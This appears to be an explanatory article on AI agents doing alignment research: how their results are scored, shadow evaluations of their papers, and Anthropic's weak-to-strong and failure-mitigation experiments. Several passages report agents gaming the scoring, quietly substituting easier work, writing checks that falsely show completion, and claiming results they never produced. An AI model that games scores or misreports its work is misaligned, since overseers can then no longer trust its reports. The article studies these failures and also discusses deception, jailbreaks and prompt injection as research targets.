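# AI agents in alignment research: what they can do, how their results are checked, and who gets the credit

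## What does it mean for an AI agent to do alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. People have done most of it, but by 2026 AI agents were doing part of it. Given a problem, they searched the literature, proposed a method, ran the experiments and wrote up the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it gives such work to agents because AI systems now help build their successors and safety research has to keep pace.

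### Measuring lies and training a model not to tell them

Suppose a developer suspects that a language model lies when a lie is convenient. A researcher can test this by asking the model a factual question in neutral terms, then asking it again in a scenario that favours a falsehood. For example, the model might play a sales agent told to close a deal on a product it has just described as faulty. If it names the fault in the neutral setting but denies it to the customer, the researcher counts a lie. Comparing the two answers helps separate lies from ignorance, which a simple count of wrong answers cannot do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines deception by a model similarly, as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured", and points to MASK, a public test, as a way to measure it.

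The developer then wants the lying to stop. A researcher can collect examples in which a model under the same kind of pressure tells the truth, train the model on them, and repeat the measurement. The researcher also has to check that the model still does its ordinary work about as well as before, because a model that refuses every question never lies but is useless.

The *target model* is the model whose behaviour the researcher tries to measure or change. Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. A sycophantic model gives up a true answer because the user believes something else. A jailbreak is a harmful request worded in a way that gets past the model's refusals.

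### Training, benchmarks and held-out tests

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the long phase that uses most of the computation, the model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, usually with far fewer examples or with people's ratings of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), post-training InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People nevertheless preferred its answers to those of a pretrained model a hundred times its size. Post-training is convenient for experiments because it takes relatively little computation. Chen and colleagues allowed each proposed method roughly 30 minutes of training on one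 graphics processor.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule may be a simple match against the correct answer, or a second language model may grade free text or a whole conversation. Raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Chen and colleagues convert each one into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

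$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model answers honestly in 40% of test cases before training and in 70% afterwards, the method has closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. A negative value means the training made the model worse.

When a researcher tries a hundred methods on one benchmark and keeps the best, its score will be partly due to luck, and the method may exploit a quirk of that benchmark. The usual protection is a *held-out test*, which the researcher does not see until the method is fixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents never saw the held-out benchmark, and the operating system blocked access to its data, so the protection did not depend on the agents obeying an instruction.

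A held-out test also stops being fully independent once someone uses it to make choices. Chen and colleagues used their held-out scores to decide which of the leading methods to examine further, so they treated the benchmark as part of the selection process for that decision. For the final check, they relied on Petri, a tool that stages adversarial conversations with a model to bring out bad behaviour.

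### What separates a research agent from a chatbot

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as an AI system that carries out at least one stage of a research project and chooses its own next action within that stage. The definition excludes cases in which a human directs every step. For example, a person could carry out a whole project on deception by asking a chatbot for a reading list, then for training code, and so on, but the chatbot would not count as a research agent because the person would decide what to do next at every point.

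Their survey distinguishes ten stages. In a project on deception they might look like this:

- **Ideation:** choosing to work on lies told under pressure.
- **Literature review:** finding out what other researchers have tried.
- **Hypothesis generation:** conjecturing, say, that honest answers in sales scenes will carry over to other scenes.
- **Experiment design:** deciding which models to train, on what data, and what to compare them with.
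- **Coding:** writing the programs.
- **Execution:** running the training and the tests.
- **Analysis:** working out whether the difference in scores is real.
- **Writing:** producing the paper.
- **Reviewing:** looking for errors in it.
- **Closed-loop iteration:** using the results to decide on the next experiment.

An agent may cover one of these stages or nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues grade systems by level of autonomy, from assistants that a person directs, through systems that complete one stage or a chain of stages, to closed-loop systems that feed results back into the next step. They distinguish the power to act from the power to judge. A system may run experiments for days without asking permission while people still decide whether the evidence is good enough. The grades are rough. A second person who regraded ten systems using only the papers' abstracts agreed with the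 original grade for half of them.

Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, or AARs, are examples of AI agents that do alignment research. Each combines a language model with software that provides web search, a place to run code, and a separate program to score the models it trains. In the version that Chen and colleagues built, each agent reads a survey of the literature and a ranking of earlier attempts, picks a method, describes it in a short paper and writes the code. It then trains the target model, submits it for scoring and posts the result where other agents can read it. Each new attempt begins in a fresh session, so the agent keeps a memory file that records what it has already tried.

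### Gradable and hard-to-supervise tasks

That loop depends on the score. A *gradable task* is a research task whose success an automatic score can measure, and alignment research includes some. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which measures how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers a method closes. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. An agent can propose a method, receive a score, and try again without a person in between.

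Other tasks have no such number. Suppose a developer must decide whether a new model is *scheming*, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The developer has results from an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a small model to deceive and a detector caught it. How much those results should add to anyone's confidence in the new model depends on whether the two models are alike in the respects that matter, which is uncertain.

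A developer cannot safely find out whether a new model would do serious damage by giving it the chance and watching, so the developer has to judge the risk in other ways. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this kind of judgement a *hard-to-supervise task*, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. These flaws matter because an agent that learns from people's approval will learn their mistakes too.

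A task can be easy to supervise even if it has no score. Few people could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can check the answer, and Bowkis and colleagues count ordinary writing as another task on which people give a reliable signal. Tasks with a score still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the benchmark and decide what a good result on it implies. Anthropic acknowledges that some alignment failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and that an audit with Petri is only a proxy for misbehaviour in the real world. An agent that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model also has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. It is probably better to treat a project as a mixture of gradable and hard-to-supervise parts than to classify the whole project as one or the other.

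### From OpenAI's plan to handing over in steps

The idea of having AI systems do alignment research predates agents that could do any of it. In August 2022, OpenAI listed it as the third part of its alignment programme, after training models with human feedback and training models to help people evaluate other models. OpenAI proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and to have that system help align its successors, because it did not expect to find a solution that would work for AI systems of every level of ability. Language models seemed suitable because they already contain much knowledge about human values and many research tasks consist of text or code. OpenAI said that its models were then not capable enough to do this work.

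OpenAI's plan assumed that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. If so, people could move from doing research to reviewing it. In the same document, OpenAI warned that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first.

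In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at large scale to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The announcement set a four-year goal, and AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, gives the deadline as mid-2027. To test the whole procedure, the team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods detected them.

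Two proposals from 2025 paid more attention to the transfer itself. In February, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued that people in his field should aim to replace themselves safely and leave most of the work on superintelligence to the systems that take over. Before that happens, he wrote, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and at least as trustworthy. He expected trustworthiness to be harder to verify. In one version of his scheme, each system that has earned this trust hands the work to a more capable successor, so that no single step requires a large leap.

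In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI labour that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues for aiming at an alignment MVP because building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and have its help with the remaining work. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP.

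In 2022, OpenAI worried that a useful research system may be about as hard to align as the final one. This worry does not refute the comparison, but if correct, it would contradict Carlsmith's further view that the MVP is much easier to align. He acknowledges that this view is open to dispute.

Carlsmith is more cautious about checking than OpenAI was, and he thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to raise a measurable score, and some resembles ordinary science, where experiments or proofs can expose a bad idea. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate by little other than thinking about it, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement on such questions much weaker. He would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to test ways of evaluating the conceptual work. People need not leave the process at any fixed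 point, and an alignment MVP may still depend on their supervision. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* tested the idea on the weak-teacher problem, which Wen and colleagues had chosen because results on it can be scored.

### What automation leaves for people to settle

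All these plans work only if someone can establish whether an agent's results are true. Carlsmith is hopeful about this where experiments can settle the question. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the same hope extends to judging whether a model is safe, since errors there could pass every human check. Ding and colleagues raise a similar concern in their survey of research agents in general: an agent can produce a finished manuscript whose central claim rests on a weak comparison, or on the one good result out of many attempts, and a reader may be unable to tell.

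Someone must also receive credit for the work and answer for it. The paper by Chen and colleagues has three human authors. They and others built the tests and the software, while agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and wrote a short paper about each, and another copy of the same model checked the code. The agents also drew on published research. Anthropic reports that 98% of their proposed methods against sycophancy used a single technique from the literature. If a developer adopted one of the methods against deception and it later turned out to have taught the model to lie less detectably, somebody would have to withdraw the claim, tell the people who relied on it and bear the consequences. In scientific publishing, that duty falls on the named authors, who in this case did not devise the method.

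## Which stages of a research project can agents carry out?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents could search the literature, propose reasonable hypotheses, run long series of experiments and produce a formatted paper with little human help. They were much less reliable at judging what their results meant and at abandoning an approach that had failed.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies that let agents take a project from a research question to a paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics, computational chemistry and quantum computing.

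### Literature review

To review the literature, an agent turns the research question into search queries, opens the papers it finds and keeps notes for the later stages. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did this well enough to impress the graders, who had spent months on the same questions. The agents used the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in text before acting. In pilot runs without this mode, the same model only skimmed the literature.

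The agents made less use of what they had found. Their final papers cited 16 and 36 works, while the human-written papers on the same questions cited 52 and 69. One grader complained that the agent's method repeated one earlier paper and covered only a fraction of another. In Lee and colleagues' study, problems with literature or originality affected 34 of 45 submissions from agents running on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and 29 of the 90 from agents running on proprietary ones.

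Invented citations are a cruder fault, and Ding and colleagues list them among the reasons to distrust a finished manuscript. Anyone can catch one by looking it up, but it takes someone who knows the field to notice that a relevant paper is missing, or that the missing paper already contains the "new" method.

### Hypothesis generation

Both graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small dataset, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to a safer one. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the graders, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

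An idea's quality is hard to judge before someone has tried it. Si and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that ideas from language models largely lose their apparent novelty once researchers carry them out. Checking whether somebody has already had an idea is easier, but developers often don't report doing it. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with any method for verifying novelty. Agents may also converge on one idea. Nearly all the methods against sycophancy from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used the same published technique.

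Agents handle hypotheses more easily when each one is small and can be tested with little time or compute. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an agent that works this way. The agent removes a known safety failure from a target model, starting from a single example of the bad behaviour. An automated behavioural audit with a tool like Petri can supply that example.

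A3 first breaks the example down and forms a hypothesis about what kind of request causes the failure. For sycophancy, the hypothesis might be that the model gives up a correct answer when the user rejects it. A companion tool, Bloom, then writes 20 requests that fit the hypothesis, and A3 adds 20 harmless counterparts, such as conversations in which the user is right to reject the model's first answer. The target model's responses show how often it fails and how often it makes the opposite mistake, such as refusing a valid correction.

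The agent sees the previous results before proposing each new hypothesis, which changes at most two features of an earlier one. In the experiments, A3 went through ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each. These small changes are good for mapping the extent of a known failure but less suited to finding an unrelated one.

### Running experiments

After mapping the failure, A3 trains the target model to avoid it. It sets aside some of the hypotheses, preferably those least like the rest, to test whether the fix carries over to new kinds of request. It then trains the model on a mix of corrective examples and ordinary training data. After checking the scores, it adjusts the mix and the training settings and tries again. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 such iterations, aiming for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

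On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, A3 raised the score on an outside test of political neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4% and cut the failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42%, while general ability barely changed. On the sycophancy hypotheses A3 had set aside itself, the failure rate was only 5.3%. The two sycophancy tests contain different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to give more weight to a benchmark the agent did not write.

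A3 did less well on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It used 85% of its training budget on ordinary data to keep the model from losing other abilities, and it reduced sycophancy by little more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues got a worse result when they reused the settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, which lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 46% to 12%.

Agents also handle the engineering around an experiment well. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents rented and configured graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve.

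Progress is fastest where the goal and the scoring method stay fixed. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run faster without breaking it. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

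Without such a score, an agent can leave out part of the work and not notice. In one of Lee and colleagues' projects, an agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program scheduled only one setting for each. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 projects by hand and found that in 21 of them, the agent had replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

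### Interpreting results

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent had to design an alarm that used a prediction model's internal workings to detect when the model's accuracy fell on new data. After several attempts failed in limited tests, the agent concluded that no signal from the model's internals could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The experiments supported only the weaker claim that the signals it tried had not helped.

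An alignment researcher who makes the same mistake might test a model for deception in six ways, find none and declare the model honest.

The agent's own review process had caught the error. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, objected that negative results on six hand-designed statistics did not establish a general conclusion. The copy listed this objection among many minor ones, and the agent gave it no more weight than the others. Finding a flaw is therefore a different skill from recognising that it invalidates the paper.

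Agents often accept their own work when the evidence doesn't justify it. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 projects and found that in 58 of them, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. They also report inadequate analysis or explanation in 104 of all 135 submissions.

Anthropic offers more favourable evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can pick a good next step in an investigation. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

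Anthropic points out that this test is not a fair comparison of people and models, because the company selected moments when the person had chosen badly. The test also presents the model with a decision, whereas an agent working alone first has to notice that there is one to make.

### Writing

An agent can turn its notes and results into a complete paper with tables, references and conference formatting, but the paper may be hard to read. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions of both papers so obscure that they asked the agents to rewrite them. One grader still called the rewritten text "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One had no figures in its main text, where the human authors had used 15.

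A worse failure is a paper that misdescribes the work behind it. Someone who reads only the paper has little chance of noticing. Lee and colleagues found that the paper and its code disagreed in 90 of the 135 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. They also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

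### Two projects from question to paper

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and its authors review the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders know the problem well enough to see mistakes that an ordinary reviewer might miss. Acceptance by anonymous reviewers would be weaker evidence of reliability, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

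Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first, which Kirgis and colleagues label Personas, is alignment research. A model's persona, meaning its stable pattern of behaviour, can affect how likely the model is to cheat during training or take actions nobody authorised. The agent had to find a way to adjust persona traits by changing the model's weights, show whether it could change one trait without disturbing the others, and test the effect on a behaviour it had not trained. The second question, TabPFN, was about the alarm for falling accuracy. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

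Each project had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and lets it delegate work to copies of itself. The agent had $3,000 of credit for the model, separate credit for graphics processors, its own computer, full web access and several automated reviewers. The deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues extended it to six after the agents submitted drafts that the automated reviewers rated below the standard for acceptance. People otherwise intervened only to fix the OpenClaw bug and to ask for the clearer rewrite.

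The graders rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The graders thought a few small findings were interesting. For example, the Personas agent found that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on harmful answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. But the graders did not think either agent had made real progress on its question.

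Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five causes of failure, including poor judgement about what publishable research requires. Both agents drew broad conclusions from small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. Their automated reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright, so the agents had less warning of fundamental problems.

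The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. When a reviewer criticized the design of an experiment, they added caveats or weakened their claims, whereas a researcher might have designed a better experiment. The resulting papers contained very thorough negative findings but few ideas.

The agents also had a closely related problem: they failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then did not fundamentally change direction in the remaining 100-plus hours. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Either agent could have handed the problem to a new copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

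The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they had instructions to use it and could check the balance at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models, having learned from text about people, have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour.

Finally, the agents did not always follow their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them, and one never used the paid review it had been told to obtain. An agent working for several days has to keep condensing its record of the work to fit the amount of text the model can process, and instructions can get lost.

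Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to see whether OpenClaw or the choice of model had caused the first run's problems. This agent found a dataset with real change over time, an improvement on the artificial ones in the first run. It still ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no original contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the first run, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

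Two papers are a very small sample, and the second model attempted only one of them. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than a neutral reviewer. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

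Giving the agents more than six days would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults, even though the human authors took months. The original agents left much of their budget unspent, and the graders complained mainly about the choice of experiments and the reasoning. Bias among the graders is harder to rule out, although automated reviewers made many of the same criticisms.

### Follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers

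Lee and colleagues' October 2026 study covers more projects and newer models. None of the projects is alignment research, but the procedure resembles a shadow evaluation. A scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to a paper they had written and stated what it would have to achieve. The agent received these requirements along with the original paper, its code and its data. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

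A submission counted as valid only if it met every condition for honesty, completeness and scientific success. None of the 135 did, and 114 failed the honesty conditions. This standard is severe because missing records can invalidate a submission whose findings are true, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. Even so, 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, and no agent fully met the scientist's standard on any project.

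Newer models did better on honesty. GPT-6 Astra met all the honesty conditions in 11 of 15 projects, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, including its own, so favourable marking may explain part of its lead. Grading against the scientists' detailed conditions leaves less room for such bias than giving an overall score would.

Lee and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.8 are hard to reconcile with what Kirgis and colleagues found using the same model. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found nothing significant in the final papers. This may be partly because they told the main agent to double-check the work it delegated, and it caught five cases in which a subagent had made up or misreported a result. Lee and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a single violation was enough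 to fail.

The two studies agree about backtracking. In 34 of the 64 projects that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a poorer solution. For a given agent, projects that took longer did not score better.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies' self-reported figures about their own work are more impressive. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing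 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it operates with full autonomy.

These percentages describe AI development in general. Mint also reports Anthropic's figures for one week in July, when safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part that AI carried out. The index could therefore rise a good deal without much change in alignment research.

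OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures activity, so it includes time spent on dead ends. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

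The size of the overall speed-up is uncertain. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, refers to research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. People may produce several times as much of some things, such as code, while the research as a whole speeds up much less.

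All of this is consistent with the shadow evaluations. An agent that "leads" a task at Anthropic has a supervisor who can stop it before it spends four days on a bad idea, and OpenAI's "intern" starts from a well-defined task. Kirgis and colleagues removed most of that help and left the agents to decide what evidence would answer the question.

Anthropic argues that agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they never acquire good research judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential to that process. The argument is more convincing for projects like A3, where somebody has already found the failure and a score shows whether the repair worked, than for projects like Personas, where the researcher must first work out what to measure.

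## What happened when agents were given alignment problems with a score?

In two experiments published in 2026, Anthropic gave its automated alignment researchers a score to raise, so they had to make few of the decisions about evidence that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had made badly. Anthropic's agents scored higher than human researchers both times, although the people worked under tighter limits. Only some of the agents' methods also worked on new data and new models.

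### A strong student with a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues published the first experiment, on training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher, in April 2026.

Burns and colleagues had studied the same problem in 2023. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some errors, and the researchers train a strong model on those labels. The strong model may copy the errors, or it may use what it already knows to become more accurate than the weak model.

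In the main test that Wen and colleagues built, the models had to say which of two chat responses was better. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about half a billion weights, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion. Both are small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. To find out how accurate the student could become, the researchers also trained it on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

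$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. Since the gap here is 20 points, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

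The experiment imitates people supervising a superhuman system, who could not calculate this score because they would not have the correct labels. Researchers hope that a method that works when they can check the answers will still work in that situation.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

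Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. They shared their findings and code, and a server returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction but did not prescribe how to work. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing for training.

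The figure of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught.

The comparison with the two authors is also uneven. They tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the authors' code to start from. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The two efforts were closer in cost. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its second experiment, the agents' $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of human work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can search cheaply than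 that they have better ideas than people.

### How one method corrects the teacher

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is. A program first prompts the untrained student to pick the better of two responses. It repeats the prompt in several wordings, with the responses in both orders, and records how strongly and consistently the student's choices favor one response.

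The program then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, such as those where the teacher's confidence was low or where the student predicts a different label with high confidence. It has no correct labels to compare against, so it searches for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two opinions. Suppose the student's leaning gives response A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right on 60% of examples like this, the chance that A is better is

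$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

and the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher were right on 90% of such examples, the chance would fall to about 0.21 and the label would favour B. The program trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the trained student's judgements to estimate the teacher's errors again, and goes through the cycle twice.

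A statistician would recognise all the parts of this method. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have, though they expect this to change if researchers optimise only for the score.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

A method that works on only one dataset is of little use for supervising future models, so Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. The researchers could adjust numerical settings but could not add or remove parts of a method.

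Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it did about twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It depended heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code. These scores are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on this data.

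The last test used Anthropic's own training system and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method raised the score on a set of helpfulness judgements by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic says it tested the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify the method as the label-correcting one above, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested in production.

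Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step. When asked to choose between two responses, the large model's preferences were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect they asked badly, because the model had to answer with a single letter and without reasoning first, but they did not try anything else. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production". That is a little strong for one attempt with one method, but it does show that a high PGR on small models does not guarantee one on large models.

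Anthropic also chose this problem because, if agents found a general way to learn from weak supervision, developers could use it to train other agents on tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging how well someone has scoped a research project. The method would have to work on tasks very unlike the ones on which the agents found it. The mixed results on code and the failure on Sonnet 4 are weak support for the hope that agents will find such a method.

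PGR is calculated from average accuracy, so it also doesn't show where the remaining errors fall. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) analyses four ways of training a strong model on weak supervision and warns that the strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples that are beyond its teacher. Average accuracy may barely change when this happens, even though these examples matter most to a developer who wants to supervise systems beyond human understanding.

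To build the test, Wen and colleagues picked two models with a usable gap between them, balanced the data so that a model could not guess the answers from a question's difficulty, and looked for submissions that gamed the score. They expect the design of such tests to become the main bottleneck. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the proposal of research directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", which overlooks the work of building the test.

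### Ten failures in small models

The second experiment, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, is closer to the work of fixing a model before release. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to reduce that failure in one small open-weight model. The researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve. They did not let the agents train it on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so that any improvement had to come from the method. Most of the training data came from templates, public datasets and the target model's own answers.

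*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a differently worded version of the paper, charts the best result for each failure as a share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The human ideas come from a comparison described later, and their scores here don't reflect whether the trained model lost other abilities.

| Failure | Target model | Agents' best method | Highest-scoring human idea |
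|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 0% |
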